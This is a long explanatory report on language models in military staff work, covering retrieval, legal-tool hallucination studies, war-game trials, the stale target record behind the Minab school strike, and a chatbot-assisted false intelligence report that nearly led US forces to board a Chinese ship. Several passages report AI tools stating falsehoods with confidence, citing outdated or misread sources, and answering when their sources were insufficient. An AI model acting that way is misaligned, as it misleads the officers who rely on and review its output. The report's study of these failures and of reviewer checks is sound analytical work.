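A structured database keeps each fact in a named field, so the model only has to translate the officer's question into a query. In this case, it looks up the maximum range in the record whose designation is exactly "G-21" and whose shell type is "standard". The database returns 17 km, or nothing if it has no such record. The empty result is useful because a text search, which ranks passages by how well they match, nearly always returns something, even if the closest match is about another gun.

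A database also handles questions that need several facts from different places. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, give the example of a question about the server used in a project. A basic system finds the project documents, which contain only the server's ID, but does not search a second database for that ID to find the specifications. The officer would have the same problem when asking how far a particular enemy battery can fire. The order of battle lists the battery's gun, a supply report lists its shells, and the handbook gives the range. If the three records use the same names, one database query can link them.

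Queries can still give wrong answers. If the model leaves out the shell type, the database may return 24 km. Someone may have typed the wrong range into the record, or failed to update it. Much of what a staff needs also doesn't fit into database fields. A rule about who may authorise a fire mission, for example, can have conditions and exceptions that take a page to explain.

A sensible design would therefore use a database for units, equipment and locations, and text search for doctrine and orders. That conclusion comes from how the two methods work. None of the studies described here compared their errors on the same questions.

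### Comparisons with and without help

Zhang and Li, the Chinese researchers whose models wrote reports on simulated battles, ran the same models in two ways. In the baseline, the models had no outside tools and did not split the job into steps. In the full system, the models extracted the data, analysed it in several rounds and used tools to calculate hit rates and draw charts. People's average scores for the reports were 0.4 to 2 points out of ten higher with the full system.

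This comparison does not measure the effect of retrieval, because both versions received the battle data. It doesn't isolate the calculator's effect either. The full system also produced charts, which probably raised its layout score, worth 20% of the total, and the published totals don't separate accuracy from the other criteria.

The closest comparison for retrieval comes from law, where Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Legal research resembles staff work in that its sources are authoritative, newer sources overrule older ones, and a wrong citation can do real harm. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and the War Department later made a similar claim for web search on GenAI.mil.

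The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so it could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the team tested the three tools and GPT-4 without retrieval on these questions and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4%.

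An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for a correct claim. The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of all complete answers.

| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
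|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% | 65% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 62% | 19% | 45% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online law and technology journal. Lexis+ AI therefore hallucinated about 60% less often than GPT-4, and Westlaw about 23% less often. With 202 questions, each rate is uncertain by roughly five to seven percentage points either way.

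Only Lexis+ AI combined a low error rate with useful coverage. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated just as rarely, but mainly because it left so many questions without a complete answer. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools had access to cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. A staff that gives its tool only a few approved manuals might likewise get fewer false answers but find many questions not fully answered.

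The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. The team told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that it would give firm answers with citations. GPT-4 may therefore have guessed at questions it would otherwise have declined. The comparison is also not between identical models. Westlaw's tool appeared to use GPT-4, but the company published few technical details.

These rates also can't be used directly in the earlier calculation about an order with 200 facts, because they are per answer, not per fact. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more places for an error. If every answer contained ten claims that could each be wrong independently, hallucination rates of 17% and 33% would mean that about 1.8% and 3.9% of claims were faulty. Some of the faulty claims would be true statements with the wrong source.

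### What the legal tools got wrong

Retrieval did not stop the tools from inventing things. Westlaw described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. More often, the source was real but the tool described it wrongly. Westlaw stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in one case. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

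Other errors attributed actions or rulings to the wrong person or court. One Westlaw answer described a defendant's action as the court's. Another presented an appeal panel's ruling as that of the full court, which had overruled the panel.

Retrieval from a headquarters' own files can also introduce errors, because the files include rejected plans. Before a commander chooses a course of action, the staff writes up two or three, and the rejected ones stay on the shared drive with their phase lines, timings and unit tasks. A search for "reserve" may find a paragraph that gives the job to Company C, from a plan the commander turned down. The model can quote that paragraph accurately, cite a genuine document from the right headquarters, and still present a rejected plan as the current one. To prevent this, the staff could label each document as a proposal or a decision and let the system search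 only decisions when it drafts an order.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises treating the study with caution because it seems to cover earlier versions of the products. The other LLRX article describes an earlier Stanford test in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of legal questions, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%, so newer models did better even without retrieval. Current legal tools are probably better too, but the figures from 2024 don't measure the improvement.

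### When the passages do not contain the answer

Retrieval can also make a model more willing to answer when it should decline to. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context*, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. They call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is how far the enemy's 3rd Battery can fire, a passage that says "the enemy's 3rd Battery has G-21 howitzers" is relevant but not sufficient, because it doesn't give the howitzers' range.

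A passage can count as sufficient even if it is wrong, for example if a misprint in the handbook gives the range as 71 km. The definition does not require accuracy, so that a program can apply it without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human judgements of sufficiency on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases.

The team then used that model to sort questions from three public sets. In one set, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages. Models often answered anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without any passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them, so all its wrong answers with retrieval were new errors. GPT-4o's rate of declining barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

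Because the models answered more questions with retrieval, they also got more right, and they did better overall. Retrieval is dangerous when the search finds too little information to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, reports that Google's small model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when it had insufficient passages.

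Those two figures give a rough estimate of how good the search has to be. Even if Gemma never erred when the passages were sufficient, its 66.1% error rate on the other questions would push its overall rate above 10.2% once more than about 15% of questions had insufficient passages. Retrieval therefore adds wrong answers unless the search finds what is needed at least about 85% of the time. The estimate ignores any difference in difficulty between the questions, and it applies to one small model from 2024.

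Models still gave wrong answers when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, and some of these mistakes came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. For example, if an officer asks whether the G-21s can hit a bridge, the model must compare their range from the handbook with the distance from the map, and it can get the comparison wrong even when it has both figures.

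One remedy is to let the model answer only when a check finds that the retrieved passages contain enough information. Joren and colleagues thought this would block too many correct answers, because the leading models still got 35% to 62% of questions right with insufficient passages. They instead combined the check with the model's own confidence, and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

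The blunt method may be better for an order. A lucky guess earns credit on a quiz, but when the retrieved passage is insufficient, a staff can't tell a correct range from a wrong one. If the model leaves the range blank, someone can look it up in the handbook in a few minutes.

By 2026, Google had built the check into a product. When the passages are insufficient, one model identifies what is missing, another writes new searches, and the system searches again. This would help with the enemy battery, because the missing range would prompt a search of the handbook. Rashtchian and Juan tested the system on 824 questions and 2,676 PDF documents. It answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four collections, only one of which held the answers. They say it improved accuracy by up to 34% over standard retrieval.

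That is a strong result on questions that require several steps, but Google was testing its own product and another model judged the answers. The announcement does not divide the remaining 9.9% into wrong answers and refusals, a distinction that matters more to a staff than the total. Searching again helps only if the collection contains the fact. If nobody has reported which shells the battery has, the system should report that the information is missing, however many searches it has run.

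### Curated references in a staff-college war game

Army officers have also tried choosing the references by hand. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a war game on 12 November 2025 in which 32 student officers fought a simulated campaign in the Indo-Pacific. Its six writers are instructors and students at the college, so the account comes mostly from people who built or used the system.

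They set up a model on Vantage, the Army's data platform, with a context window of 128,000 tokens. The window held the exercise scenario, the relevant joint publications, handbooks on the enemy and a set of "missile-math" tables giving the probability that a missile destroys its target. This material was about a thousandth the size of Park and colleagues' collection. Using a small set chosen in advance leaves fewer irrelevant passages that the model could mistake for relevant ones, but somebody has to know what the game will need.

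The officers also standardized the format of the inputs. They drew a grid of letters and numbers over the map so that the model could refer to a square instead of working out positions. Each row of their planning spreadsheet began with the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. They used prepared prompts to tell the model to use the tables and return its results in a set layout.

A fixed table prevents a model from making up a probability, provided the model reads the right row. In the tables, the chance of a kill ranged from 10% to 38%, depending on how well protected the target was. For 20 missiles fired at separate targets, the expected number of kills is 2 at 10% and 7.6 at 38%. A model that confused the two probabilities would be wrong by a factor of almost four while still citing the correct source.

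Supplying authoritative tables was not enough by itself to prevent errors, and the officers had to correct the model. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and some of its loss estimates were too optimistic compared with the tables. Either the model had not used the tables properly, or they had dropped out of its context, which the officers had to restore several times when it reached its limit.

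The two groups with AI completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while teams without it finished one or two. The AI groups also identified 40% more risks and possible branches of the plan, and in the sixth turn the model flagged a fuel shortage that the sustainment planners had missed. These results concern speed and breadth. The account gives no count of false statements for either type of group and reports no run of the same model without the reference data.

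It says that earlier versions without these elements lost track of the context or favoured the American side too much, but it gives no figures for this comparison. The game left little time to collect any. Each turn produced 100 to 200 data points with references to doctrine, and the officers reviewed them in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds, which is less than a second per data point.

### Instructions to cite and to stop

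Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, relied more on instructions. Noll was a student at the same college, where McConnell teaches. Noll's staff group had no intelligence officer and had to work out in an exercise which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The group used Claude with unclassified material, outside the military's own systems.

The group first wrote five files that Claude could consult, each describing one staff product, such as an intelligence estimate or a plan for collecting information. The file for the collection plan lists the manuals that govern the plan and the questions Claude must ask before starting. The rule mentioned earlier, that Claude should ask for a missing unit designation, comes from this file. The group then loaded the scenario documents and added standing instructions to "Stay grounded in provided sources; cite explicitly",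 and to pause and ask if anything was missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

Over the exercise, the group gave Claude 40 injects, the scripted reports that organisers feed to players. After each one, Claude wrote a report on how the new information fitted the earlier evidence. By the end, it put the chance of one enemy course of action at 60% to 65% and of another at 30% to 35%. The students thought the enemy's bridging equipment was more important than Claude did.

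The instructions address the fault that Joren and colleagues measured by telling Claude to pause when the passages are insufficient. But nothing in the software enforces them, and another instruction works against them by telling Claude to recommend a better method if one exists. Noll and McConnell say that this allows "creative (hallucinated) solutions" as long as Claude explains them. A staff could keep both rules by applying the rule about pausing to facts and the rule about better methods to suggestions, and by having Claude label each fact and suggestion as such.

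Noll and McConnell did not test their method against a baseline without the instructions or the documents, and they report no error count. They also don't say how often Claude stopped to ask a question, or which course of action the enemy was actually following.

The same exercise could supply the missing comparison with little extra work. Someone could run the 40 injects four times, with and without the documents, and in each case with and without the instruction to stop. Before the runs with documents, they could remove from them 20 facts that the reports need, such as the range of a rocket launcher or the parent unit of a bridging company. They could then count how often Claude asked for the missing fact, left it out or made one up.

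## What happens when the source is out of date or classified

Even when a search finds the right passage and the model copies it correctly, the answer will be false if the passage is out of date. Classified sources contain facts that no public text does, but they go out of date too. The public evidence on both points is thin. It consists of one case from the Army's doctrine writers and press reports about a missile strike that rest mostly on unnamed officials. The rest of this section is inferred from how the systems work.

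### How a correct fact goes out of date

A model's own knowledge stops at its training cut-off, the date of the newest text its developers used. If that text ends in January, the developer releases the model in August, and a staff uses it for a year, the model will be 19 months out of date by the end. Because a model predicts likely text, it may well give an old rule even when its training text includes the new one. A manual that was in force for eight years has left behind eight years of lesson plans, slides and articles, while its replacement may have had only a few months of them before the cut-off.

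Retrieval can supply outdated text as well as newer text, because superseded manuals stay online beside their replacements, sometimes under the same number, as with FM 6-0. The old and new editions share most of their vocabulary, so a search that compares words or meanings can't reliably identify the one in force.

If a reorganisation moves a battalion to another brigade but leaves its name unchanged, nothing in an old document shows that the parent unit it lists is now wrong. If the battalion's name changes instead, a model given both old and new reports may treat it as two battalions and count its tanks twice.

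Positions go out of date fastest. An enemy company at a crossroads at 0200 can be 60 km away by 0500 if it drives at 20 km/h. A report that it was there at 0200 remains true, but if a model leaves out the time and writes "the company is at the crossroads", the summary can be out of date by 0500.

### The doctrine directorate's test question

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the Army's manuals. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that the directorate's AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The person creating the test noticed only because they were an expert on the topic.

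Stenson doesn't name the manual or the tool, and DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* noted that it was unclear which data the directorate's tools drew on. If the tool found the old manual in its collection, someone can remove it. If the model reproduced the old rule from its training data, removing the manual won't help, and the tool has to search the current edition before it answers.

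An outdated source is harder to catch than an invented one. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a writer at the directorate, says in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the most common hallucination he sees is an invented source, such as a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones. A checker can catch that by searching for the article. An outdated manual does exist and states the rule exactly as the model gave it, so the checker also has to find out whether that edition is still in force.

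Richard Creed Jr., who leads the directorate, told Stenson that "humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy," and added that this works only if people know their subject. The directorate also gives every writer basic training in AI and plans to have one specialist in each of its divisions.

The rule suits an organisation that publishes the manuals and knows which ones are current. It protects other headquarters less well, because people's knowledge goes out of date too. A logistics officer who last studied the sustainment manual five years ago could read every line and still approve outdated doctrine because it matches what he learned. The study-guide questions in Ruiz and Sell's test of Army models had also gone out of date.

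### Effective dates, removal and ranking

Software can do part of this check. Whoever manages a document collection can give each passage the date it takes effect and, once a replacement appears, the date it ends. The search then leaves out any passage not in force on the day of the question. This suits manuals because the Army announces which publication replaces which. The dates have to apply to individual chapters, though, because one manual may replace only part of another, as FM 5-0 did with the old FM 6-0.

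Deleting old editions from the collection is simpler, but copies remain on shared drives, and unit procedures and slides still quote them. Deletion also doesn't change what the model learned in training. A staff may still need an old edition, for example to check which rule applied at the time of an accident last year.

Another method keeps everything but ranks newer documents higher. A simple version is

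score = similarity × 2^(−age/h)

Here h is the half-life, the age at which a document's score falls by half. If h is one year, a current manual published four years ago, with a similarity of 0.9 to the question, scores 0.9 ÷ 16, or about 0.06. A slide deck from last week that copies a rule from the replaced manual, with a similarity of 0.6, scores about 0.59. The search ranks the outdated rule above the current manual because the slides are newer.

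A longer half-life would fix that example but make others worse. With a half-life of ten years, yesterday's report of an enemy position would score almost the same as this morning's. Each kind of fact needs its own half-life, so someone has to decide how quickly each kind changes.

### The stale record at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and US records still classified it as a military site.

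The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the military's investigation described these preliminary findings anonymously. The newspaper's analysis of satellite images showed that a fence had gone up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016.

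An earlier Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), says that a US intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The record could have had a recent "last reviewed" date and still had the wrong classification.

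The Pentagon's main target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. A congressional watchdog found "long-standing deficiencies" in it in 2020. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes it as authoritative because the move to its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Its entries can still be wrong, since "authoritative" refers only to the database's official status. The doctrine also calls it a baseline source on installations and military forces, so an intelligence estimate that relied on the Minab entry would have repeated the mistake.

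Warnings about outdated records did not prevent strikes either. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* recounts a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so to move quickly, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

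The order in which analysts updated the records made matters worse. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), also summarising CNN, says that they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones for later. That order is reasonable for checking locations, since buildings don't move, but a building's use can change. A database therefore needs one expiry date for a building's location and a shorter one for its use.

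It is less clear how far newer imagery would have helped. The Los Angeles Times cites reporting that the targeting staff's imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that this imagery did not show the school. Yet commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the military's imagery was older or less clear than the reports suggest, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised them.

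The Pentagon has published no findings. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg article, carried by The Straits Times in October 2026, said that officials meant to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the US elections at the earliest. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

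### Whether a language model was involved in the strike

No public evidence shows that a language model created the false record or chose the school as a target. The classification was years old, and the analyst questioned it in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It is unknown whether a model later summarised the record or helped move it up the list.

Centcom planned its strikes with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents. According to The New York Times, Claude helps find points of interest for intelligence officers but "does not directly create targets". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes a larger role,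 in which Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the school strike.

The accounts also differ on how far to blame AI in general. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile the target lists. By September, officials involved in the investigation were telling Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated information. Both accounts can be true if some people kept a bad record and others assumed the software would flag it. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Criticism of Maven doesn't establish that a language model failed,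 because Maven combines several kinds of AI.

The official database supported this false statement, so on this evidence it was not a hallucination, which is a claim with no support in the model's sources. If Claude did summarise the record, even a faithful summary would have described the school as a military facility.

The strike also has a precedent from long before language models. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, the military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

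Software might still catch outdated records in future. Albergotti argues that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That holds only if someone tells the system to search and its network can reach the internet. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often it raised false alarms. If such a tool flags hundreds of records on a busy night, commanders may override its warnings, as they reportedly did the earlier ones.

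Once a fact is flagged, someone must also find out what is true now. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence set out to update several thousand old target records. The work required new satellite pictures and other intelligence, and the critical updates alone took more than a year.

### What classified access can fix

Secrecy does not make a source more accurate or current. At Minab, a secret database was wrong about a school that, according to Albergotti, Reuters could find in Iranian business listings. Classified sources do contain facts that public text leaves out, such as where an enemy battery was last night, the actual range of a new missile or where the neighbouring division has drawn its phase lines. A model without access to these facts can only decline to answer or guess.

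The doctrine writers faced a mild form of this problem. They began with the Army's CamoGPT because it was then the only tool with access to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Creed calls access to data "the foundational measure of whether the tools are useful to us".

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much access to classified sources could help. Suppose an intelligence estimate contains 100 facts. On an unclassified network, the tool finds sources for 70 of them and misreads 5%, which gives 3.5 expected errors. It guesses the other 30 and gets 60% wrong, which adds 18. On a secret network, it finds sources for all 100 and still misreads 5%, so the expected number of errors falls from 21.5 to 5. If four of the secret records are out of date, the total rises to about nine, and the tool will cite a genuine secret document for each of the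 extra errors.

The 5% remains because secret text goes through the same retrieval steps as any other text, and errors can occur at each step. Even in a war game held at the secret level, Donovan had to guess at movement times because it had access to data but no calculator.

Merging sources may become harder. If two agencies use different names for the same enemy battery, a model that combines their reports may describe two batteries. If they use the same name for two different batteries, the model may describe one battery that moved 30 km overnight.

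Other gaps come from access rules. Within a classification level, some information sits in compartments that only people with specific approval may open. Suppose a compartmented report shows that an enemy battery has moved, while the general database still lists it at its old site. If a planner without access to the compartment asks the tool where the battery is, the tool has to exclude the new report before the model reads anything, or the report's contents could leak into the answer. The tool then returns the old site with a correct citation. It may be unable to warn the planner that something is missing, because the report's existence may itself be secret.

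The analyst's remark about Minab was inaccessible because, according to reports, two systems were not linked. The reports mention no compartment. Linking the systems would fix that kind of gap, but a compartment blocks access deliberately, so a staff needs someone with wider access to check the answer.

Data owners may also withhold material from an AI tool. DefenseScoop reports that the military's top authority on bomb-disposal technology warned technicians against uploading closely guarded technical material to AI models, including those on Pentagon platforms. A model on those platforms would then have to answer questions about explosive devices without the best source.

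### Separate networks and unpublished error rates

The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks, so that a leak from one does not expose the others. A model on the unclassified network can't search a secret database, and nobody may paste a secret report into it. A staff that wants to use the same model for unclassified and secret work needs a separate copy on each network.

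The copies can start out identical and later become different versions. A new version has to pass a security review before anyone installs it on a classified network, and the people who maintain it there need clearances. Palantir has staff with clearances inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, to keep its software running. If approval takes six months, the model in the earlier example is 25 months behind instead of 19 by the end of its year of use.

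Documents can lag in the same way, because a closed network has no live connection to the public web and somebody has to transfer each new manual to it. Until that happens, an officer on the secret network may retrieve an edition that the public site has already replaced. The web search that the Pentagon advertised for Gemini on GenAI.mil can't correct this on such a network.

None of the official or unofficial accounts described here gives an error rate for a language model working on classified data. The military may have measured error rates and kept the results secret. It has some good reasons to, since a published list of errors could reveal the correct facts, and an error rate for enemy equipment could show an opponent which deceptions are likely to work. The companies often can't provide this information either. According to The Next Web, Amodei said that Anthropic lacked access and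 could not tell exactly how the military had used Claude in the Iran war.

To estimate how often a tool on a classified network will misread or wrongly merge documents, a staff has to rely on the same model's results with unclassified documents. Those results apply only if both networks run the same version of the model.

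## How reviewers catch invented facts and why they miss some

One error involving secret intelligence did become public. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had written with a chatbot's help, was false. By the time officials found the mistake, a boarding party was getting ready and military aircraft were in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

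### What is known about the ship report

The account rests on CNN's unnamed sources, and the later articles cited here repeat it without adding sources. Four people said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. CNN got no response from the Pentagon or from US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated.

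An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from intercepted transmissions and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

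CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot made up the nuclear components or mistook something real for them. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used in both ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is also unclear what checks the report went through before release and whether the analyst knew about the error.

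Most of the articles say that the chatbot combined the two kinds of intelligence, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed both into it. The difference is important because the analyst would have had the evidence on screen if they pasted it in, but may never have opened the sources if the system searched for it.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one anonymous person's judgement. One source also told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools spread, but the articles give no number.

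### Where a check could have stopped it

The analyst had the first chance to check the chatbot's answer, by comparing it with the manifest. A mismatch would not have proved the answer wrong, because smugglers falsify manifests. But the analyst would then have needed an intercept that contradicted the manifest to support the answer, and could have looked for one.

The second chance came at the formatting step, which added no evidence but made the finding look as if it had gone through the usual process. A formatting tool could copy each claim's source reference into the report and leave a visible blank where there was none, which would have been hard to overlook beside "nuclear weapons components".

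Whoever released the report could also have asked to see the manifest entry or the intercept. But officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying information from AI tools, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says there are no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting either. Even a label saying that AI had helped write the report would have warned its readers, who seem to have learned of AI's role only when they examined the intelligence shortly before the planned boarding.

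That late examination caught the error, but if the officials looked again because boarding a Chinese ship was so risky, they might have missed the same error in a report about a small fishing boat.

Checks like these need people who know the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said after the strike on the Iranian school that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely fill posts in it as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

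### Why a reviewer reads past a false sentence

A model's false sentences show no sign of doubt, as the captains at Fort Polk warned, so a reviewer doesn't see the question marks and vague phrases that an unsure officer often leaves. A standard format can also mislead readers, because they take it as a sign that somebody followed the normal procedure, but a model can reproduce the format without following the procedure.

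Merging sources makes errors harder to trace. Suppose one ship's manifest lists pumps, and an intercept mentions "special equipment" on another ship. If a summary combines these into a claim that the first ship carries special pumps, each part of the claim comes from a real source, but neither source supports the whole claim. Unless the summary shows which words came from which source, a reviewer has to search both to find the mistake.

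Pressure to work quickly leaves reviewers less time for that search. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI was pressing analysts to produce and share information faster. The volume of AI-assisted work is also large, with more than 1.3 million people using GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to the department's figures in TechRadar.

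Reviewers may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. A reviewer can approve a false phase line because the draft contains it, or forget a bridge's weight limit because the draft doesn't mention one.

### Experiments with aircraft and wrong advice

In the largest experiment described here, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and the picture hid some of the features. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

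After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they don't show how often the AI misled people. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice, and a reviewer who doesn't know the subject of an order is in much the same position.

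A later version did count mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

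Those percentages appear to include trials where the AI was right, so they understate the risk from a wrong answer. For trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. They still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

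Cadets also changed their answer more often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time) than when they heard it was still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Officers might likewise check a draft more carefully if they knew the tool's measured error rate.

These results do not measure how often an officer would miss an error in an order. The participants had one aircraft to judge and a guide to its features, while a reviewer may have to check 200 facts against half a dozen sources. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

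### The experiments on "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School describe three main experiments in which people were given a chatbot and puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, followed hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

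In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. That rose to 68.5% when a faulty chatbot was available, so its errors added about 14 percentage points. When the chatbot was right, the share of correct answers rose from 45.8% to 71.0%, a larger change of about 25 points.

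People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers did not measurably reduce their confidence. If officers react the same way, a reviewer's confidence in a draft is poor evidence that the draft is correct.

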